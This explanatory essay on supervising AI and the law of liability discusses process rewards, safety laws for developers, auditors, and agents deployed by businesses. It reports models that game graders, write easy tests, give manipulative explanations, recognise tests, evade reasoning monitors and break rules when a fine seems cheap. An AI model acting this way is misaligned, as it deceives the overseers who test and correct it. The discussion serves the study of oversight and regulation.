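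Another commenter questioned whether a complicated process is easier to understand than a system trained for a clear result. The failures of thousands of lines of hand-written code can be harder to predict than those of such a system, so people might make better use of their limited time by defining the result they want. A third commenter worried that a fixed process would stop a system from finding methods better than those people already know. Ought's plan partly allows for this, because the system can propose its own way of dividing up a task, but someone must still be able to judge the proposal.

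The first part of the argument is stronger. New Zealand's leaky buildings show what can happen when a regulator relies on results that take years to appear. The second part is weaker because an overseer's judgment of each step is also a measure, and the experiments with graders show how a model can game it. Smaller steps that people understand should make gaming harder, but nobody has shown that every important task divides into such steps.

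### Rewarding foresight

A related proposal would let an AI system act in the world but never train it on the results of its actions. Instead, an overseer rewards each step the system proposes according to how good an idea it seems in advance. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind named this approach MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted because each step earns only its own reward, but the overseer can think as far ahead as they like.

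Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives both steps credit for the pass, so the model can learn to write very easy tests. Under MONA, the overseer judges the tests as soon as the model has written them, and a later pass adds nothing to the reward for writing them. Training then doesn't favor easy tests unless the overseer fails to notice that they are easy. Delaware's judges similarly assessed Trans Union's directors mainly on what the board could have known when it approved the sale.

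Steven Byrnes examined an earlier version of the idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). The main danger the approach addresses is that a system might gain money or influence while working on a project, find that this helps it finish, and so learn to seek more. If consequences never affect the reward, training will not reinforce such behaviour unless the overseer approves of it beforehand. Byrnes thinks the approach largely solves this problem.

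But it also trains the system to persuade its overseers. Byrnes expects the system's explanations of proposed steps to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and sometimes plainly false where nobody can check them. He considers this much less dangerous than training a system to seek power, but it could still do serious harm in a business or a benefits office.

He also doubts that short-sighted training guarantees short-sighted goals. A system has to think about the future to predict what an overseer will approve, and in doing so it may develop preferences about the future that training never corrects. It might act on those preferences only once it is capable enough to get away with it.

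The approach may also limit what the system learns and make it harder to oversee. A person who sends an email learns from the reply, but this system learns only whether the email seemed like a good idea. To judge a step late in a long project, the overseer might need to understand nearly all the earlier steps. Byrnes thinks a company that trained its systems this way would fall well behind one that trained on results, which would give companies a reason to avoid the approach.

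### Reasoning that nobody can see

Judging a model's steps requires seeing them, but its written reasoning may leave out some of the steps that led to the answer. Rewarding or penalising a model for the content of its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less honest.

Visible reasoning is becoming less useful for another reason. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to do so. The institute says other ways of monitoring models cannot yet fully replace reading their reasoning.

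If a model can work out a hard answer internally, the steps it writes down may be an explanation composed for the reader, much like a board's minutes. A grader can check whether the explanation is valid, which is useful to a student learning maths, but cannot tell whether the model reached its answer that way. This is a problem for both process rewards and audits of models trained on outcomes.

Judging a model by its results is also harder if it can recognise a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did. OpenAI reported in its system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

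A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it, and the test results can then be badly wrong about how it behaves in ordinary work. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. It will break its instructions in only 2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Making tests harder to tell from ordinary work would help, as would checking a random sample of ordinary work.

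## Laws for AI developers: safety duties and liability for harm

A badly trained or tested AI model can harm people who have never dealt with its developer. California, New York and the European Union have responded mainly with process rules, which make the largest developers plan for disasters and publish their plans. Older liability law mostly determines whether a developer also pays when a disaster happens. Some campaigners want to tighten that law, and some companies want to relax it.

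No study has yet measured the effect of any of these laws on harm. The oldest duties took effect in August 2025, and the disasters they target are so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence that the duties work. The only evidence so far is what the laws require and how similar rules have worked elsewhere.

### Safety plans in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's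 control.

Before releasing a new model, these developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amended Act omits the original's ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have carried fines of up to $30 million.

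Both laws are management-based rules. If a developer promises ten tests in its framework, the state can fine it for skipping one even if nothing goes wrong, but not if it runs all ten and the model then contributes to 1,000 deaths. Victims can't sue over a breach of the RAISE Act, but they keep any claims they have under other laws, and their lawyers could use the published framework to show what the developer knew.

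A law that punishes broken promises also gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act alone for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Whoever was right in this case, a regulator will struggle to enforce an ambiguous promise.

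### Testing duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All these developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks they find. They must protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

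These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. A voluntary code explains how to comply, and developers that sign it generally agree to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The Act does not give victims a claim for damages.

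### A federal bill for audits and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, would go further than the state laws. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

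Every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need a framework and a yearly outside audit of whether they had followed it. The very largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Judging the framework itself would be an advance on American meat inspection, in which inspectors could check only whether a factory followed its plan.

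However, the standard for "good enough" is weak. A developer's safeguards would pass if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Read literally, a model expected to bring $500 billion of benefits could pass with a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, since the expected harm is $100 billion. It could pass even if a $10 million precaution would remove the danger. Skipping that precaution would be negligent under Learned Hand's test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents.

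The incident reports may be more useful. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that loses control of a model, or has one stolen, must report it on that ground only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody was hurt. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so regulators would learn more from them about which developers are careless.

Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, but the developer would have to tell the government how it had responded and what the verifier thought of the response. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten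 years.

Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so the bill may not cover some dangerous models. It would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, which would displace much of what California and New York have done. Ordinary state liability law would still apply, and complying with the bill would not protect developers from lawsuits.

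### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord in September 2026, agreeing to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the accord also covers internal risk reviews and boards of directors that independently review the auditors' reports.

In December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes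 that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit is unfinished.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | None required | $3 million per repeat violation |
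| EU AI Act | In force | Independent testing under a voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor hired by 31 December | None |

The accuracy of an audit depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These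 auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The FRONTIER Act would ban financial ties between developers and auditors, as well as audit fees that depend on the findings. But developers would still choose and pay their auditors, as offshore oil firms usually do, which creates the same risk of lenient reports. The government could assign auditors instead, as in Gujarat, although few organisations yet have the skill to audit an AI developer.

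The bill would give verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would become a verifier, since one mistake could lead to a trillion-dollar claim. A verifier would still risk its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. Verifiers would therefore face a rule based on results, while the developers they checked would mostly face rules about process.

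### Why European product liability depends on a defect

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

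Lawyers often call this strict liability, but it doesn't cover all harm involving a product. If it did, a knife maker would owe money for every cut finger and a carmaker for every crash. Looking for a defect lets a court distinguish harm caused by a bad product from harm caused by an ordinary product used badly.

Defects are harder to identify in AI models than in most factory goods. If a bottle explodes, a court can compare it with millions that did not. But every copy of a model is the same, so the claimant has to show that the model itself was less safe than people could expect. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, and doctors do so once in 5,000. A patient harmed by the advice may struggle to prove that the chatbot was defective. The court would probably ask how rival models perform and whether the developer could have prevented the error, which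 is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

In most EU countries a developer can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for models that their developers do not fully understand.

The directive also lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that breaks a process rule can therefore be easier to sue, though following the rules does not usually protect it from liability.

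A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law, such as victims of discrimination by an AI system. It would have kept negligence as the standard rather than replacing it with strict liability, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about risky systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a developer's carelessness had caused what the system did. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022, said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

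### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states to adopt. The bill would classify developing the most powerful models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting, so developers would have to pay for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect or carelessness. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption to critical infrastructure.

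If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. The bill exempts businesses that use a developer's models, and the developer could not use contracts to pass the cost to them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only the developer has the evidence. Strict liability solves part of this problem, but victims would still have to prove that a model caused the harm. If terrorists released a virus, a court would need to know whether they had used an AI model, which one, and whether it had provided information they could not have found elsewhere. Much of that evidence would also be in the developer's records.

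### Protection in return for safety reports

Illinois's SB 3444, which has not been enacted, would move the law in the opposite direction. It would protect a developer from liability for harm that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

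Like Delaware's exculpation clauses, the bill would excuse ordinary carelessness, but the victims would be strangers rather than shareholders who had voted for the clause. Oddly, a developer would be liable if its carelessness killed ten people but not if it killed a thousand. California and New York already require similar reports without giving protection in return, which weakens supporters' case for using protection to encourage developers to publish.

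As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified when the harm occurred. The legislature did not pass that version.

A certificate is better evidence of care than a developer's report on itself. But the defence would have applied even if the certifier had missed an obvious danger, and it would have given developers a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The law could instead presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and let victims rebut that presumption with other evidence. Developers would keep some of the incentive to seek certification, and a certifier's mistake would not by itself decide the case.

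### A catastrophe larger than the developer

Scholars disagree about which kind of rule the law should mainly rely on. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules, because AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for detailed technical requirements. They compare such rules to a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner stays in control. Ramakrishnan favours negligence, while others, including the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, favour strict liability.

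Suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and each year its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. Extra testing would cost $200 million a year and halve the chance. It would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year, five times its cost. The table shows what the developer would save on average by doing the tests. The savings on fines are based on rules that require the tests and regulators who always notice when a developer skips them.

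| Rule | Yearly saving from doing the tests |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million |
| Negligence, if courts would clearly require the tests | $100 million |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting all year | $365 million |
| EU AI Act, if the developer's revenue is $50 billion | $1.5 billion |

Neither kind of liability gives the developer enough reason to run the tests, because it could pay for only 5% of the damage. Negligence gives it a somewhat stronger incentive, as it did for the medium-sized demolition company, but only if the developer knows that a court would require these tests, and there is little settled practice to show what a court would require. New York's fine is far too small. The federal and European fines could be large enough, even if regulators caught the developer only some of the time. If the fine were $1.5 billion,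 a 14% chance of having to pay it would justify the tests.

Fines work here because regulators can impose them before the catastrophe, while the developer can still pay. But they apply only if the developer's plan or the regulator requires the right tests, and the developer may know far more about the danger than the regulator. Management-based rules are therefore the best of these approaches for the largest catastrophes, provided that someone capable checks the plans. Otherwise, developers are likely to comply only on paper.

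Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way for liability to cover the risk of catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had also risked such a catastrophe. In the example, $1.9 trillion of the harm would be beyond the developer's means. If these smaller accidents are 50 times as common as catastrophes, an extra $38 billion in damages for each one, which the developer could afford, would make it face the full expected cost.

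The arithmetic works, but the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. Courts normally don't have to make such estimates under strict liability. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and often limit them to a small multiple of the actual harm. The scheme would fail entirely if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

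Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which the Future of Life Institute's bill does not. An insurer could insist on the tests, but no private insurer could cover a $2 trillion loss. Even if a policy paid $300 billion on top of the developer's own assets, victims would receive only a fifth of what they were owed.

### Frequent small harms

Suppose a model sometimes deletes people's personal files. Each year a million people lose $200 each, or $200 million in total, and a $20 million repair would prevent half of the losses. The American safety laws would not require the repair because they concern only catastrophic risks, so the developer could comply fully with its framework without fixing the fault.

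Liability suits this problem better, since the developer can easily pay. But few people will sue over $200, whatever the liability rule. If only 5% of the losses led to compensation, the $20 million repair would save the developer just $5 million in damages. If a class action raised the share to 30%, the repair would save $30 million, and the developer would make it. The new European directive helps because it covers lost personal data, has no minimum claim, and allows consumer groups to sue on behalf of many people.

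A claimant can also learn much more from a million cases than from one. If rival models delete files a tenth as often, luck cannot explain the difference, and the claimant has good evidence of a defect. Under strict liability, claimants would not even need to show a defect, but they would still need to prove that the model had deleted their files.

But strict liability could discourage services that do more good than harm. Suppose a free medical chatbot prevents 1,000 deaths a year and causes 50 that no reasonable precaution could avoid. Its developer would pay for the 50 deaths and receive nothing for the lives saved, so it might close the service. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would owe nothing and could keep the service running. This is the best argument for negligence in ordinary cases, although it is weaker if the developer can charge users for the benefit.

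The Future of Life Institute's bill covers some small harms because it adds up deaths over any 12-month period. A chatbot that killed two people a week would cause 104 deaths in a year and make its developer strictly liable for all of them, but with 99 deaths the developer would owe nothing under the bill. A bereaved family would need to find out about the other deaths to know whether it had a claim, and a developer close to the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the cause of a few deaths.

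Negligence law and disclosure requirements can also support each other. Ramakrishnan's worry that developers may avoid looking for dangers is less serious if the law requires them to look and publish the results. A developer that has reported a danger will also struggle to argue in court later that it did not know about it.

### How well disclosure works

California, New York and the EU rely heavily on disclosure, and evidence of its effects in other industries is mixed. In *The Impacts of the “Right to Know”* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied a rule that made larger American water suppliers mail a yearly quality report to every customer. The rule reduced violations of drinking water standards among suppliers in Massachusetts by 30% to 44%.

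An early study of hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows seemed just as encouraging, but a later one found no sign that the grades had helped once it accounted for a salmonella outbreak. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% after the grades appeared. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the records and found that the outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before the grades began.

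Water reports compare measured contaminant levels with legal limits, so a customer can see whether the supplier met them. AI safety frameworks have no common limits like these. Each developer chooses its own tests and decides what result would be worrying, and few readers can tell whether it chose well. Developers can also leave out trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, and the public can't check whether the omissions are justified.

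In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in November and said that it understated the acceleration.

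An understatement can be honest, and laws like New York's exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. But outsiders cannot easily spot an understatement without internal data, and the published assessment left out much of that data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to show such evidence to a licensed verifier, and the government could request the verifier's full report.

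## Businesses that put AI agents to work

Most businesses that use an AI agent did not build its model and know less about it than the developer does. But they choose the agent's goal, the accounts and data it can reach, and the customers it deals with. Courts and legislatures have to decide what such a business owes when its agent does something nobody intended.

### A goal without a method

Suppose a bank gives an AI agent the goal of reducing missed loan repayments. The agent might send borrowers reminders, offer them easier terms, call them ten times a day, or stop lending in poorer districts. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent's user sets only the goal. The agent picks the means, changes them as it learns more, and can recruit other AI systems to help. The bank can't list every permitted step, because it bought the agent partly to avoid working those steps out. But if the bank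 looks only at repayment figures, it may rate harassment as highly as polite reminders.

The bank can ask the agent to explain a strange decision, but the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones behind the decision. The agent may also act differently next time, so one failure doesn't reliably predict what it will do later.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt compares these difficulties with older ones in agency law, which governs people who act for others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt notes that people have always had to deal with agents who know more than they do, have wide discretion and may be disloyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentive pay, supervision and punishment will work as well on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret, at a speed and scale that people can't match. An AI agent also owns nothing and so can't pay damages, which means that liability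 can influence only the people and companies behind it.

Each of those companies has only some of the relevant information. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it. Another firm may adapt the model for lending. The bank knows its borrowers, but the other two may not tell it about faults they have found, because they want to protect commercial secrets.

### Results in principle, diligence in practice

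Data protection law in Britain and the EU makes organisations responsible for handling personal data lawfully and fairly, and for showing that they have done so. British financial rules similarly require firms to achieve outcomes such as fair treatment of customers, and hold some senior managers personally responsible. Reed and colleagues argue that an organisation cannot avoid responsibility under data protection law by blaming an autonomous system, because using one is itself a decision about how to process the data. Regulators rejected a similar excuse in the Dutch benefits scandal.

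The EU AI Act mostly gives process duties to businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes such as credit scoring. They must follow the developer's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, check the data they put in, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it has become risky. Reed and colleagues object that an official can confirm most of these steps were taken without judging how well the business did them, and that the steps help only if legislators guessed correctly which ones prevent harm.

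In practice the two approaches may differ less than they seem to. Suppose a bank's AI agent gives 20 of its 50,000 customers unsuitable advice. The bank has failed to achieve the required outcome, but regulators' enforcement policies often suggest that a firm that followed their published guidance need only put things right for the future. Regulators mainly expect firms to have a system for assessing risks, adding safeguards and correcting failures. No such system prevents every failure, so a regulator will struggle to justify a heavy penalty for a few bad cases at a bank whose system looked sound. Reed and colleagues call the resulting standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty.

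This inference is based on regulators' published policies, not a count of penalties, so it is unclear how far the duties soften. Regulators have been less forgiving when a product's basic design caused the harm. French, British, Italian and Greek authorities acted against Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion images of faces. They treated the automated collection as the company's own act.

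It is reasonable to soften the outcome rule somewhat, since 20 failures among 50,000 customers may be due more to chance than to carelessness. But the regulator then has to decide whether the bank's safeguards were good enough, the difficult judgment an outcome rule was supposed to avoid.

### Records that count against the firm

A firm that monitors its AI agent well also creates evidence that a regulator can use against it. Suppose a regulator can prove one breach in ten at a bank that keeps few records and one in two at a bank that logs everything, and it fines the bank £1 million for each breach it proves. The average fine per breach is then £100,000 at the first bank and £500,000 at the second. The second bank pays less in total only if its logs help it prevent more than four in five breaches.

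Several regulators can also take an interest in the same log. Reed and colleagues give the example of a lender that discovers bias through monitoring that its financial regulator required. The discovery could put the lender in breach of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act at once, and the lender can no longer claim it had no reason to know.

Regulators can correct this incentive by punishing firms that fail to monitor, or by fining firms much less for breaches they find and report themselves. In the example, a fine of £200,000 for self-reported breaches would lower the second bank's average cost to £100,000, the same as the first bank's.

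Records can affect juries as well. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a patient's brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 49% when people also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

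It is fair to expect a doctor to look again after a correct warning, but jurors need to know how often the warnings are wrong before they can judge a doctor who ignored one. In another experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Businesses can therefore protect themselves by recording careful work as well as warnings, though they may also be tempted to add steps mainly for the record.

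### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Courts and legislatures have mostly refused to let a business blame its AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's simple chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada denied responsibility for the answer, which a British Columbia tribunal interpreted as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

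The tribunal based its decision on negligence. But Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little evidence besides the wrong answer. When a business offers no evidence about its process, a negligence rule can work much like a rule that judges by results.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, stated in July 2026 that under English law an AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, and that existing rules such as negligence determine which people or companies are liable.

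Reed and colleagues note that the law usually holds people responsible for a machine or a human agent only if they could have foreseen the risk and failed to take precautions. Unexpected behaviour makes AI agents difficult to manage, so a business might escape liability because nobody could have predicted what its agent did.

One way to close the gap is to treat the business like an employer. Employers generally have to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if they hired and supervised the employee well. For an AI agent, a court would need a way to decide whether the agent had performed badly. Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether it did at least as well as a human would have in the same situation. Under the resulting hybrid rule, the court would judge the agent's conduct, and the business would pay for harm caused by bad conduct even if the business itself had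 been careful. The comparison with a human is easy if an agent telephones a borrower ten times a day, but harder if an agent makes fewer mistakes than people do, including some that no person would make.

Colorado has moved away from making businesses responsible for preventing harm. A 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed it, then in 2026 replaced the duty of care with rules that focus on notice and explanation. A rejected job applicant may learn that a business used AI, but will need another law to show that the business should have prevented the discrimination.

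### Acne prescriptions in three stages

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses structured clinical data and photographs of the patient's face, and can choose only from a list of approved treatments. It serves adults and does not treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

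For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

A physician who approves prescriptions beforehand can stop a mistake from reaching the patient, if they notice it. A daily review finds the same mistakes a little later, when the physician can still tell the patient to stop using a cream but can't undo a reaction to it. A weekly sample does little for most individual patients, because nobody looks at their prescriptions. It is mainly useful for estimating how often the system makes mistakes.

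In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals of each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Suppose Nolla's physicians also sample 10%, and Nolla's system writes 10,000 prescriptions in the final stage. The table shows the chance that the physicians find at least one error, if they recognise every error they see.

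| True error rate | 100 approved beforehand | 600 checked by the end of the daily reviews | 1,000 sampled from the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 45% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6% | 10% |

The sample can measure common errors well. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 40 disagreements, enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Not every disagreement is an error, since two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams.

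An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear about once in the sample, and about nine more such errors would go unchecked. A single error in 1,000 prescriptions is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000, a range too wide to show whether the system is safer than a doctor. The evidence also becomes less relevant whenever the company changes the model.

A program can catch some rare errors by checking every prescription for known dangers, such as a retinoid cream for someone who is pregnant, but it won't catch errors that nobody thought to list. A physician's review won't catch every misdiagnosis either, because the physician may be looking at the same misleading photograph. Following up with patients would reveal some of these mistakes. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*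 reported that the state had focused first on core safety measures and planned to add public health outcomes later.

The reviewers' independence matters too. Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. That makes it easier to fix problems quickly, but an outside physician would be a more convincing judge of borderline cases.

### Human review in name only

Utah has relaxed a process rule for Nolla, the requirement that a licensed person prescribe. Nolla may operate only if it follows the agreed safety procedure, but following it does not protect the company from lawsuits by injured patients. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and it leaves patients free to sue under any law that the state has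 not expressly waived.

In November, Utah officials published a draft law that would go further. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft distinguishes systems that act only after "meaningful review", in which a licensed clinician considers each output for the individual patient and can change it before it takes effect. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless a clinician objects would not count. Nor would review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge them. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot could qualify under these rules.

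The definition is useful because a business can easily put a human's name on decisions that nobody has considered. But real review of every prescription removes much of the saving that AI offers, so the draft would let autonomous systems operate under temporary agreements with the state, like Nolla's.

Patients could sue whoever controls such a system for malpractice, as they could sue a doctor. That would include the developer and anyone able in practice to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, so patients would not have to work out how to divide the blame among several companies. But a hospital that only adjusted the settings might have to pay for a fault in the model, unless its contract let it recover the money from the developer.

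### Agents that weigh a rule against a fine

Businesses often try to control an AI agent by adding rules to its standing instructions. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* with 12 models acting as a purchasing assistant for an imaginary company that wanted to keep costs down. An employee asked for toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took five days longer. They told the assistant about a regulation on purchases above $1,000, varying the wording, and ran each version 25 times.

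When the instructions said that the regulation "now requires" certified suppliers, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models. Some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, but compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely.

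Buying from the cheapest supplier saved $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine was $480, so an agent that treated the fine as a price would break the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres introduced a fine for lateness.

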